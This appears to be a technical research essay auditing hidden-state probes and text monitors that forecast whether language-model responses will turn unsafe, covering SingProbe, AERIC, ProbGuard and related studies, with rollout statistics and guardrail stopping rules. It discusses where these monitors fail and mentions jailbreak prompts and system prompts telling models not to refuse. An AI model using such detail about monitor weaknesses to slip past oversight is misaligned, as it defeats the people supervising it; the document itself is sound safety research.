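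A test on two models can separate information about the model from information about the text. Both models continue the same prefixes, and the test measures the difference between their unsafe rates on each prefix. A text classifier that doesn't receive the model's identity as input always predicts a difference of zero. Two text classifiers, each trained on one model's rollouts, can predict some of the differences. The hidden states add useful information if two probes trained in the same way predict the differences more accurately than the two text classifiers. With 16 rollouts per model and the variance estimated earlier for Qwen3-8B, the difference on a single prefix has a standard error of about 0.11, so the comparison needs several hundred prefixes.

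A test should also measure what the probe adds to the text classifier, because two equally good forecasts may contain the same information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) did this for factual errors, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to recall identifiers from two public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained an invented identifier. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

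Li and colleagues built a baseline from five predictors, based on the answer itself, its form, its wording, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They then added the score of a hidden-state probe and measured the gain in AUROC. The gain was 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama on the recall task, and 0.0289 and 0.0596 on the multiple-choice questions.

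The probe performed better by itself on the recall task, but it added less to the visible text there. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the generated identifiers already reached an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A probe's performance by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds.

The gain also depended on how much text the baseline could use. Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline used the full response as well as the chosen option. The text predictors used only the frequencies of words and character sequences, so a language model given the same text might reduce the gain further. But the baseline also included token probabilities and repeated samples, which a text classifier doesn't have.

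### Probes and text monitors on reasoning

The best-known evidence in favour of hidden states comes from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, by Chan, Yong and Bach. They gave harmful prompts to five open models that reason in writing before they answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used each benchmark's own evaluator to label the answer safe or unsafe. Each cut has only one answer, so the study doesn't measure how often answers from the same cut are unsafe.

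The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the partial reasoning, reduced to 50 numbers. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned ModernBERT (a comparatively small text model), and the benchmarks' evaluators applied to the reasoning instead of the answer. The table compares the probe with the best text monitor, chosen separately for each measure. Both measures are out of 100, with a safe answer as the positive case.

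| Reasoning model | Prompts | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | AUPRC, probe | AUPRC, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
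| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 in every row, often by a wide margin. But F1 depends on each monitor's threshold, and the probe's advantage is less consistent on AUPRC, which measures ranking. By that measure, the probe is level with the text monitor for s1.1-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and behind a text monitor for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The monitor ahead of it is the StrongReject evaluator, which Chan and colleagues applied to each paragraph of the reasoning and which was not trained to predict what this model would do next.

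Only one text monitor in the full comparison, ModernBERT, was trained on the same labels as the probe. For s1.1-7B its AUPRC was 47.9, 41.6 and 73.3 on the three sets of prompts, well below the probe's. The gap is evidence for the probe, but much of it could be due to a shortage of training data. The StrongReject data contain about 10,000 examples from only 313 prompts, and neighbouring examples differ by one sentence. That is very little data for fine-tuning a text model, and ModernBERT's F1 on SORRY-Bench had a standard deviation of 11 points across random seeds. The probe did well with as few as 50 examples. The ModernBERT results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are also identical to those for s1.1-7B, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

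Seven computer science graduate students tried the same task on 60 examples. Those who had seen 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and the others averaged 57. Several said that a model could describe a request as harmful in its reasoning and still comply in its answer. Even careful readers find a model's text hard to interpret when they don't know how the model usually behaves.

Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe could predict the answer that followed the complete reasoning. For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They didn't run the text monitors on this task, so the results are not evidence that hidden states give an earlier warning than text.

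### The forward-looking signal in AERIC

*AERIC* makes the stronger claim that hidden states can contain forward-looking information "not fully recoverable from surface text alone". The component meant to use this information is the future-hazard head. For a prefix of $t$ tokens from a response with its onset at token $o$, the training label is

$$z_t = 1 \text{ if } 0 \le o - t \le 16, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

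The first head is a linear function of a hidden state compressed to 128 numbers. A second head lowers the score when it detects a safe or supportive continuation. A third compares the current state with a summary of the prompt's states, and was trained to score unsafe responses above safe ones to the same prompt.

The onsets come from FineHarm's fixed texts, not from continuations by Qwen3-8B or Gemma. So this training doesn't use the main advantage of hidden states, which is that they belong to the model that will write the continuation.

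The baselines, Qwen3Guard-Stream, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, were used without further training. None had been trained to predict the 16-token label, so the comparison can't show how well a text classifier trained on it would do. The main AUROCs also come from scores at the end of completed responses, when there is no continuation left to predict. On that test the full AERIC monitor, reading Qwen3-8B, reached 0.714 on a set of unsafe dialogues and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. On the same sets, the future-hazard head alone reached 0.684 and 0.687, and Qwen3Guard-Stream reached 0.683 and 0.822. AERIC's lead therefore comes from its other two heads, although a test on completed text doesn't suit the future-hazard head.

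Another experiment measured how early AERIC raises an alarm. The models answered harmful prompts under a system prompt that told them not to refuse. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which AERIC raised an alarm within the first 8 tokens of the response, and within the first 64.

| Monitored model | Prompts | AERIC, 8 tokens | AERIC, 64 tokens | Best other guard, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
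| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 57.5 | 64.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | HarmBench | 34.4 | 46.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SocialHarmBench | 63.5 | 68.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | SocialHarmBench | 67.6 | 73.6 | 33.2 |

Between 74 and 93% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when most of the available information is in the prompt. Since every prompt was harmful, a monitor that only recognised harmful requests would appear to perform just as well. The thresholds also differed, as AERIC's allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in its calibration data, while the other guards used their built-in decisions.

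The experiment counts alarms without checking whether the responses became harmful. The other guards flagged few of Qwen3-8B's answers. Those guards may have been slow, or many of the answers may have been harmless despite the system prompt, in which case many of AERIC's alarms were false. Rollouts from the point of each alarm would show which explanation is right.

### Three inputs for the same forecast

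*ProbGuard* comes closest to a fair comparison, and its guardrail did much better reading text than reading hidden states. Huang and colleagues trained three versions of the guardrail on the same targets to predict the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that were unsafe. One version read the tokens of the prefix, another read hidden states, and the standard version read the model's next-token probabilities. They then tested the versions on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

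| Input | Brier, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B | Brier, Llama 3 8B | Brier, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.0159 | 0.0179 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Hidden states | 0.0886 | 0.0290 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0249 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |

The hidden states can't explain the poor result in the middle row. The version that reads tokens is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, so it started with the same weights as the model it monitored. Before fine-tuning, it would have computed the same hidden states that the probe received, at every layer and token, if given the same input. Fine-tuning could then adapt the whole network to the forecast, so this version could find anything the probe could find in the hidden states.

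The design of the hidden-state reader is a more likely explanation. The paper calls it a probe and doesn't give its layer or size, so it may have been a small classifier compared with a model that had eight billion trainable parameters. Its low ECE and high Brier score suggest that its forecasts stayed close to the average rate. This poor performance is surprising because the linear probes of Ri and colleagues predicted refusals well from a single hidden state, though on other models and a mixed set of prompts. A bad choice of layer or too little training could explain it.

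Size alone may not explain the gap, since a version of ProbGuard with only 0.6 billion parameters, using next-token probabilities, had a Brier score of about 0.022. To find out how much the hidden states can help prediction, one would train probes on several layers and on the states of all ten tokens, with the same rollout targets, and increase the probes' size until the error stops falling.

The evidence from reasoning models and from *ProbGuard* is compatible. In both cases, the method better suited to the amount of training data did better. A linear probe beat a text model trained on only a few hundred prompts, and a large text model trained on 3,000 prompts with 16 rollouts per prefix beat a probe. The main practical reason to use hidden states is therefore that a small probe gets some of the benefit of a large text model with almost no extra compute.

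The next-token probabilities, which also come from the monitored model, improved on the tokens' Brier score by only 11% for Qwen3-8B, but by 21% for Llama and 22% for Gemma. This is the expected pattern if the token and probability versions both learned only from Qwen3-8B's rollouts, as the paper indicates. Signals from the monitored model help more when the token version hasn't been trained on that model's behaviour. But each model wrote its own prefixes, so the experiment doesn't show how the forecasts compare when two models continue the same text.

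*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that a much simpler text reader, a search for refusal keywords, came close to a signal from inside the model. The study covered 720 responses from four models to jailbreak prompts. Its internal signal was the time at which the model's raw scores for words typical of refusal first exceeded those for words typical of compliance, such as "Sure". Across all responses, this signal predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.748 for the keyword search. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and attack, the keyword search did better, at 0.702 compared with 0.679. Some of the internal signal's advantage in the pooled data therefore came from differences between models and attacks.

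### Prediction without causation

A signal can predict a continuation without causing it. A probe on the film chatbot might detect that the user has asked about the ending, which predicts spoilers, but erasing that signal from the hidden state might leave the chatbot just as likely to name the murderer. A guardrail that only stops responses doesn't need a causal signal. When Park and colleagues replaced every response that showed no sign of refusal in its first five tokens, successful attacks fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. The drop came from replacing the text, so it would have been the same even if the signal had no influence on the model.

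Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by changing the signal needs to know whether the signal causes the behaviour. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link they found may be only a correlation. A result from Park and colleagues suggests one way such a correlation could arise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for compliance and refusal words usually shifted one token before the corresponding signal in a middle layer. Park and colleagues suggest that the word just written may have changed the next hidden state. If so, a probe on that state would partly record what the model had already written.

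A monitor can also make an accurate forecast when the model has no plan to produce harmful content. Suppose a model has a 2% chance at every token of starting to produce harmful content, independently of everything before. The probability that it does so within the next 50 tokens is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 0.64. A monitor could learn to forecast 0.64 even though nothing in the model represents the harmful sentence in advance.

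Hidden states can represent more of the future than the next token, at least for artificial sequences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from artificial processes with hidden modes. In such a process, two modes might both produce A or B next with equal probability, after which one always produces C and the other always produces D. The next-token probabilities are the same in both modes, so predicting the letter after that requires keeping track of the mode. The paper reports that a language model's hidden states come to reflect the probabilities of the modes as the model reads a sequence.

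In ordinary prose, hidden states may predict only a short way ahead. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) argues that people plan only a few words ahead when they write, and that models pick up this short-range structure as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. The forking tokens described in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* also limit how far ahead hidden states can predict, because the state before a token is randomly sampled can contain the odds but not the result.

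To show that a probe's signal drives unsafe continuations, an experimenter has to change the signal and measure the unsafe rate again. For a linear probe with direction $w$, the steps would be:

1. Take about 100 safe prefixes and sample 32 rollouts from each with the model unchanged.
2. Add a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state at the last token of each prefix, and sample 32 new rollouts. Do the same after subtracting it.
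3. Repeat step 2 with random directions of the same length.
4. Have a judge that doesn't use the probe label every response, and check that the text is still coherent.

The signal has a causal effect if the unsafe rate rises when the experimenter adds $w$ and falls when they subtract it, and both changes are clearly larger than those from random directions. With these numbers, the test would usually detect an average change of about three percentage points if the effect is similar for all prefixes. The probe's own score can't serve as the outcome, because adding $w$ raises it automatically. The coherence check is necessary because a disrupted model may write nonsense, which a judge would label safe.

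Changing the hidden state might affect the unsafe rate only by changing the next word, for example from "I" to "Sure". To test for a longer-range effect, the experimenter can force the same next few tokens with and without the change. Any remaining difference in the unsafe rate must then come from the altered state, which the model still uses to compute later tokens.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found that models were easier to steer through their hidden activations at tokens where they were more uncertain about the outcome. Steering experiments should therefore give the clearest results on prefixes with unsafe rates between about 0.2 and 0.8. If steering doesn't change the rate even there, the signal may be a by-product that doesn't affect the continuations, or the model may have the same information at other layers or tokens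 that the experiment didn't change.

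## An audit of the SingProbe test

The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains two experiments with rollouts. In the first, the Sing Team tested whether the score of a safe prefix predicts how often its continuations turn unsafe. In the second, they discarded high-scoring partial responses and measured how often the remaining ones turned unsafe. The first experiment is fairly good evidence that the score ranks safe prefixes by risk. The second experiment's numbers are more striking, but a monitor that only detects existing harm could have produced them.

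### The first experiment

The Sing Team tested a probe with 5.18 million parameters on Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion. The team collected 500 prompts, each paired with a response prefix annotated as safe. It calls 350 pairs "unsafe-origin" and 150 "safe-origin", presumably after the label of the response each prefix came from. It recorded the safety score at the last token of each prefix, then had the model write eight continuations of each. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, a separate guard model, labelled each completed response safe or unsafe.

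The overall unsafe rate was 0.1203, which works out to 481 of 4,000 rollouts. When the Sing Team grouped the prefixes by score, the rate rose from about 0.02 in the lowest group to 0.08, 0.14, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.43 in the five highest.

The Sing Team argues that the "safe" annotations and the early recording of the score rule out the possibility that the score merely reacts to harmful content. It takes the trend as evidence that the hidden state at a safe prefix contains information about how the possible continuations will turn out. The abstract of the first version of the *SingProbe Technical Report*, from 31 August 2026, also says that the scores "can anticipate future generation risk". The later abstract drops that phrase, but the experiment and its interpretation remain in the body.

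The text gives neither the number of score groups nor their sizes. The calculations below assume ten groups of 50 prefixes, which is consistent with the rates. Ten equal groups with an average rate of 0.12 must have rates that add up to 1.20. The five highest add up to 1.01, which leaves 0.19 for the other five, a plausible total if they rise from 0.02 towards 0.08. Any number of equal groups from nine to about 13 would work, but eight would not, because their rates would add up to only 0.96, less than the total for the five highest.

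These rates also give a rough estimate of the AUROC, which the Sing Team doesn't report for this experiment. Using the ten groups as scores gives about 0.77 on single rollouts, only slightly above the 0.76 reached by the imaginary film-site monitor, which used no information about the response.

### Mislabelled prefixes

The Sing Team's conclusion depends on the annotations being right. Suppose some prefixes in the top group were already unsafe and the rest turned unsafe at the average rate of 0.12. The share $m$ of unsafe prefixes would then have to satisfy

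$$m + (1-m)\times 0.12 = 0.43,$$

which gives $m = 0.35$, or about 18 of the 50 prefixes.

These 18 mislabelled prefixes would be 35% of the top group but less than 4% of the 500 in the test. SingProbe detects harm well enough to concentrate them in the top group. On the larger version of SingStreamBench, its token-level AUROC for telling harmful text from the safe text before it is 0.93. If the rest of the top group had the same rate as the group below it, 0.20, about 14 mislabelled prefixes would be enough.

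Explaining the whole curve by mislabelling is much harder. The table shows how many mislabelled prefixes each group would need if every safe prefix had a rate of 0.02.

| Score group | Unsafe rate | Mislabelled prefixes needed, out of 50 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.02 | 0 |
| Second to fifth | 0.04 on average (calculated) | about 1 each |
| Sixth | 0.08 | 3 |
| Seventh | 0.14 | 6 |
| Eighth | 0.16 | 7 |
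| Ninth | 0.20 | 9 |
| Highest | 0.43 | 21 |

The total is about 51 mislabelled prefixes, or 10% of all prefixes, and 30 of them would lie outside the top group. A good detector should not give middling scores to so many unsafe prefixes. Mislabelling could therefore explain much of the steep rise at the end, but probably not the gradual rise before it.

The error rate is hard to judge because the Sing Team doesn't name the source of the prefixes. SingStreamBench is the most likely source. People checked only 210 of its samples, so if each sample supplied one prefix, at least 290 of the 500 prefixes would have labels from language models alone. The Sing Team also doesn't report how many onsets people moved when they checked the 210 samples, which would have given a direct estimate of the error rate.

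The existing rollouts can help test whether mislabelling explains the top group's unsafe rate. A prefix that already contains harm should have eight unsafe rollouts out of eight, apart from judge errors. If mislabelling is the explanation, about 18 of the group's 50 prefixes should show this pattern. If only five do, at most five are mislabelled, and the other 45 would still have an average unsafe rate of 0.37.

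### Origin, overlap and the prompt

The score might instead reflect only whether a prefix came from a safe or an unsafe response. If the 150 safe-origin prefixes never turned unsafe, all 481 unsafe rollouts came from the other 350 prefixes, whose unsafe rate is $481/2{,}800$, or 0.17. A score based only on origin could not reach a higher rate in any large group, and its AUROC would be at most 0.67. Origin could therefore explain a large part of the difference between the bottom and the middle of the curve, but not the 0.43 at the top.

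The probe may also have been trained on some of the test responses, because its training data and SingStreamBench both draw on public safety datasets. The Sing Team used only the official training splits for the probe, but it doesn't describe a check for overlap with the 500 prefixes. If the probe had memorised the verdicts on some of these responses, its scores could reflect the origin of their prefixes. But the same limit applies: information about origin can't raise the rate above 0.17, so memorised verdicts alone don't explain the top group either.

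The calculation also shows that rollouts were necessary, because the original label is a poor substitute for the monitored model's behaviour. All 350 unsafe-origin prefixes became unsafe in their original responses, but Ling-3.0-flash continued them unsafely at most 17% of the time.

The harmfulness of the prompt is a more serious alternative explanation because no such limit applies to it. Ling-3.0-flash might usually refuse harmful requests but often comply with a few kinds. If the top 50 prefixes all came from responses to those kinds of request, with an average unsafe rate of 0.43, a score based only on the request would reproduce the reported result.

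The probe has access to this information. At every token of the response, it gives a safety score and eight scores for the intent of the prompt, and the Sing Team trained all of them together. Averaged over a response, the intent scores classify prompts with an average F1 of 0.87 on six benchmarks. The hidden states of response tokens must therefore contain a good deal of information about the prompt.

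The training data pairs unsafe prompts with both harmful responses and refusals, which makes the probe less likely to base its safety score on the prompt alone. But the prompt is still informative, because the synthetic benign prompts have only harmless responses. An ambiguous opening is therefore more likely to belong to an unsafe response when it follows an unsafe prompt than when it follows a benign one. A probe that learned this would give the same opening a higher score after an unsafe prompt.

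The low end of the curve could have an equally simple explanation. If many safe-origin prefixes begin with a refusal, detecting the refusal would be enough to predict that the response will stay safe. That forecast would be correct and based on the response, but easy to make. A safe-origin prefix might also run almost to the end of its response, leaving the model little to add. The Sing Team reports neither the lengths of the prefixes nor where it cut the safe responses.

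### Precision of the rates and errors of the judge

The highest group would contain 400 rollouts. If all of them were independent, the standard error of its rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{400}} = 0.025.$$

If the eight rollouts from each prefix always agreed, there would be only 50 independent outcomes, and the standard error would be 0.07. The true standard error should lie between that and the value for fully independent rollouts, so the 95% interval is between ±0.05 and ±0.14.

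It could be wider if several prefixes share a question, as some samples in SingStreamBench do. If the top 50 prefixes came from only 20 questions, and all prefixes for a question behaved alike, the standard error would be 0.11. Even then, the difference of 0.41 between the highest and lowest groups would be nearly four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall rise.

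The differences between the middle groups are less certain. The difference between 0.14 and 0.16 is smaller than its standard error even if all rollouts are independent. The difference between 0.14 and 0.20 is 2.3 standard errors if rollouts are independent, but only 0.8 if rollouts from the same prefix always have the same outcome. The rates rise in order, as the Sing Team emphasises, but a repeat of the experiment could easily put some of these groups in a different order.

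The standard error also depends on the assumption that the groups are equal in size. The Sing Team refers to score intervals, and if these have equal widths, the top one may hold few prefixes. If it held only ten, the standard error of the 0.43 figure would be between 0.06 and 0.16.

The judge's errors probably matter less. When detectors were compared on responses that Ling-3.0-flash had written freely to HarmBench prompts, the judge, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, agreed with the majority of the other three on 93.9% of responses and had an F1 of 0.79. It follows that the judge and the majority both called 11.6% of the responses unsafe and disagreed on 6.1%. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, the judge would have flagged only 7% of the responses the majority called safe.

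If the judge's false-positive rate were 7%, the true unsafe rate in the top group would be about 0.39 instead of 0.43. In the lowest group, the judge labeled only 2% of continuations unsafe, so few of them can be false positives. False positives could explain the whole difference between the groups only if the judge mislabeled about 40% of the safe continuations in the top group. But the other detectors could share some of the judge's errors, and the Sing Team reports no human labels for the continuations.

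It also doesn't state the temperature or the length limit for the continuations, so someone who repeats the experiment might find a different overall rate even if neither experiment contains an error.

### Discarding risky branches

For the second experiment, the Sing Team chose 16 safe prefixes, which it calls roots, for which three to five of the first eight rollouts had been unsafe. It sampled 24 different 64-token continuations from each root, giving 384 partial responses, or branches. It recorded the score at the end of each branch and then sampled eight completions from there, 3,072 in all.

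It used these completions to simulate a decoder that discards the branches with the highest scores. It compared this decoder with one that discards branches at random, averaged over 200 random orders, and with an oracle that discards the branches with the highest observed unsafe rates. The last column of the table shows what a hypothetical monitor that only detects existing harm would achieve under assumptions explained below.

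| Branches discarded | Random | SingProbe | Oracle | Detector only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | about 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 90% | about 0.76 | about 0.22 | near 0 | 0.22 |

Matching the oracle at 50% looks remarkable, but it requires less than it seems to. If all branches have an average rate of 0.76 and the retained half has 0.53, the discarded half must have had

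$$2 \times 0.76 - 0.53 = 0.99.$$

Almost every completion of the discarded branches was unsafe. When half or more of the branches are certain to end unsafe, any score that discards only such branches matches the oracle, regardless of how it orders them. The result shows that the score picked out branches that were nearly certain to end unsafe, with very few mistakes, but not that it can rank branches as well as the oracle when their risks differ in degree.

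Beyond 50%, where finer distinctions are necessary, the score did worse than the oracle. The Sing Team reports that SingProbe's curve levelled off at about 0.22 to 0.23, and concludes that the probe ranks the lower-risk branches less precisely. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe here, because the oracle chooses branches using the same eight completions that measure its success, and so benefits from luck. A branch with a true unsafe rate of 0.2 has a 17% chance of showing no unsafe completions, and the oracle would then treat it as perfectly safe. Choosing branches using four completions and measuring on the other four would remove this advantage.

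### Detection in place of a forecast

The roots are safe, because each had at least three rollouts that the judge called safe throughout. But the Sing Team doesn't report checking whether the 64 new tokens in each branch already contained something harmful. If those tokens did, SingProbe would only have to detect that harm to identify a branch whose completions all count as unsafe.

There is good reason to expect this if the roots include prefixes of unsafe responses, cut just before the first harmful sentence, as in SingStreamBench. A model that continues such a prefix in the same direction will often reach the harmful content within 64 tokens.

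A calculation shows how well detection could explain the result. Suppose a share $m$ of the branches was already unsafe, the rest turned unsafe at a rate of 0.22, and the score separated the two groups perfectly but carried no other information. Then $m$ must be 0.69, or about 266 branches, to give the overall rate of 0.76. Discarding half of all branches would lower the rate to 0.52. Once the decoder had discarded all 266, the rate would stay at 0.22 however many more it discarded.

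This monitor doesn't forecast anything, yet it reproduces the reported rates and the levelling-off. A true forecaster could produce the same numbers, for example if many branches ended with "Here are the steps:" and nothing harmful yet, so the figures can't settle which explanation is right. Even allowing for rounding, all eight completions were unsafe for at least 150 of the 192 discarded branches, so those branches lack the safe completion that would prove their text was still harmless. Someone would have to read the ends of the branches to find out whether it was.

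### The unexpected rate of 0.76

The average unsafe rate over the branches was 0.76, which is also higher than the choice of roots suggests. Each root had three to five unsafe rollouts out of eight, an observed rate between 0.375 and 0.625. Sampling 64 tokens and then completing the response should give about the same rate as completing it directly, because a prefix's rate is the average of the rates after its possible continuations.

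One possible cause is the requirement that the 24 pieces of text be different. If the Sing Team discarded repeats, it probably lost more refusals than harmful answers, because models often repeat the same refusal. Removing about two-thirds of the safe branches would raise a rate of 0.50 to 0.76. Refusals shorter than 64 tokens may also have dropped out, since there was nothing left to continue. Using a higher temperature to get more variety could also have changed the rate.

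The selection of roots may also have contributed. A root with a true unsafe rate of 0.76 has a 29% chance of showing three to five unsafe rollouts out of eight. If most of the risky prefixes in the first experiment had true rates this high, the true rates of the chosen roots could have averaged near 0.76. Comparing each root's unsafe rate in the two experiments would show whether this happened.

Discarding half the branches reduced the rate by 30% compared with random pruning, but the remaining 0.53 is about the same as the roots' starting rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the procedure makes the model safer than ordinary sampling from the same prefixes.

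The results also appear to pool the branches of all 16 roots. Selecting branches by score could then lower the average risk by discarding most branches of the riskiest roots, whereas a real decoder has to choose among the branches of one prompt. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, however many completions the Sing Team generated for each.

### A medical probe that looks ahead

The Sing Team also built SingProbe-Med for a medical language model with 100 billion parameters. One of its four signals estimates whether the response will contain a confirmable medical error within the next 1 to 32 tokens. Another marks the first point where the error can be confirmed. When the combined signals indicate enough risk, the system changes how the model chooses its next tokens.

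Among harmful responses with a confirmable error, 55% of the first interventions came at or before the point where the error became confirmable. That 55% includes interventions exactly at that point, which a detector could trigger. It also combines all four signals, so it doesn't show how well the forward-looking signal works by itself. The Sing Team didn't sample several continuations from the points of intervention, so the result is evidence about timing and doesn't show whether the signal matches the rate of future errors.

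### The four claims and the smallest missing checks

The Sing Team could settle much of what remains with the data it already has.

- **Ranking across safe prefixes:** The first experiment supports this claim for Ling-3.0-flash on this collection of prompts. The main doubt is how much of the rise at the top comes from mislabelled prefixes. Publishing the score, origin, length and eight verdicts for each prefix would cost nothing. Two people could also reread the top 50 prefixes without knowing their scores.
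- **Ranking within one prompt:** Neither experiment tests this claim as reported, but the second has almost the right design, with 24 equally long branches for each prompt. The missing steps are to read the 384 branch ends, drop the unsafe ones, and subtract each root's average from its scores and rates. If half the branches remained, the test would usually detect an observed correlation of about 0.21. It would apply only to these 16 prompts. Sampling eight responses to each bare prompt of the first experiment, at most 4,000 rollouts, would show separately how much the prompt alone predicts.
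- **Information beyond the text:** The report has no text-only baseline for either experiment. The Sing Team has already built probes for 29 models, including Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is about as large as Ling-3.0-flash. It could run that model on the same 500 prefixes and check whether its probe predicts Ling's unsafe rates equally well. A text classifier trained on Ling's rollouts would be a harder test. ProbGuard, from Huang and colleagues, would be a useful comparison from outside because it doesn't need hidden states.
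- **The score as a probability:** The text doesn't give the average score in each group, so nobody can compare it with the unsafe rate. The training loss suggests that the scores will be too low. For its tests on freely written responses, the Sing Team used a version of the probe with an adjusted bias, which shifts all scores up or down without changing their order. It doesn't say whether the rollout experiments used this version. Reporting the average scores, and the calibration error before and after a correction fitted on half the prompts, would answer the question.

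The audit could also compare SingProbe with three other probes without new rollouts. The Sing Team trained these on Ling-3.0-flash with the same data, using plain averaging, Anthropic's weighted loss and Kelp's loss. The plain-averaging probe located harmful text less accurately than SingProbe, with an average token-level AUROC of 0.923 against 0.948. But plain averaging doesn't reduce the weight of harmless openings in unsafe responses, so it might give better forecasts. Scoring the 500 prefixes with all four probes would show whether training a better detector makes the forecast worse.

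People outside Ant Group can't easily reanalyse the original data. Two days after the report came out, inclusionAI's *SingProbe* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed the 210 checked samples of SingStreamBench and probes for two Ling models, but not the 500 pairs or the rollouts. But outsiders can repeat the experiment with new prefixes. The model card for inclusionAI's *Ling3-SingProbe* (2026) describes software that returns the safety score and the eight intent scores for every generated token. It covers Ling-3.0-tiny, which has 7.9 billion parameters and needs much less compute to run than the model in the original test.

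## What a tested forecast is worth on live traffic

A guardrail has to turn its forecast into a decision to stop the response or let it continue. Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrong stop, meaning that the response would have stayed safe, and $C_h$ the cost of a harmful response that reaches the user. For a prefix with conditional unsafe rate $V$, stopping costs $(1-V)\,C_w$ on average, and letting the response run costs $V\,C_h$. Stopping is cheaper when

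$$V > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_h}.$$

If a spoiler annoys the film site's users as much as four needlessly cut-off answers, the threshold is 0.2. The rule applies to a monitor's score only if the score is calibrated.

In SingProbe's highest score group, 43% of responses ended unsafely. At that rate, 57 of every 100 stopped responses would have ended safely. Stopping them all is still worthwhile if a harmful response is more than 1.33 times as bad as stopping a safe one.

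Developers often choose thresholds without weighing missed harms against wrong stops. Huang and colleagues set the threshold of every guardrail in their jailbreak test to maximise F1 on held-out prompts. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the number of alarms plus the number of unsafe cases. Flagging one more case with probability $p$ of being unsafe adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. For a calibrated score and a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is therefore 0.4, which is right only if a missed harm is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong stop. An F1 of 0.8 implies this ratio however serious the harm is.

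For the most serious harms, the stopping rule requires more precision than sampling can provide. If missing a harm is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly stopping a response, the rule is to stop when the probability of an unsafe continuation exceeds about 0.0001. Showing that a single prefix is below that threshold would take about 30,000 rollouts, all of them safe.

### Stopping now or waiting

The rule above compares stopping now with never stopping. A real guardrail can also wait and stop the response later, when the harm appears. Suppose a detector watches the rest of the response, misses a share $m$ of the harmful continuations and wrongly stops a share $f$ of the safe ones. Waiting then costs $V m\,C_h + (1-V) f\,C_w$, and stopping now is cheaper only when

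$$V > \frac{(1-f)\,C_w}{(1-f)\,C_w + m\,C_h}.$$

With a detector that misses 10% of spoilers and wrongly stops 2% of safe answers, the film site's threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.71, so a forecast of 0.43 would no longer justify a stop.

This assumes that the detector acts before the user reads the harmful text, which requires holding back some of the response. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the user a sentence only after a guard model has checked it. The check runs while the language model writes the next sentence. In a simulation with replayed responses, this added 36 milliseconds to the whole response at generation speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second, and about 100 milliseconds at 320. When this delay is acceptable, an early forecast adds little protection against harm that a detector can recognise.

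A forecast may be more useful for choosing which responses to check more closely. Suppose running a more expensive guard on a response costs one hundredth as much as a wrong stop, and the guard catches nine out of ten spoilers that would otherwise get through. It is worth running when $V$ exceeds $0.01/(0.9 \times 4)$, or about 0.003. With a threshold that low, a forecast that is right only a few times in a hundred can still save money.

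### One high score or several in a row

A guardrail that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a safe response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a falsely high score, about 5% of safe 500-token responses will trigger a stop. Requiring two high scores in a row would nearly eliminate these false stops if the errors were independent, but neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so falsely high scores tend to come in runs. If half of the runs last longer than one token, requiring two high scores only halves the number of false stops.

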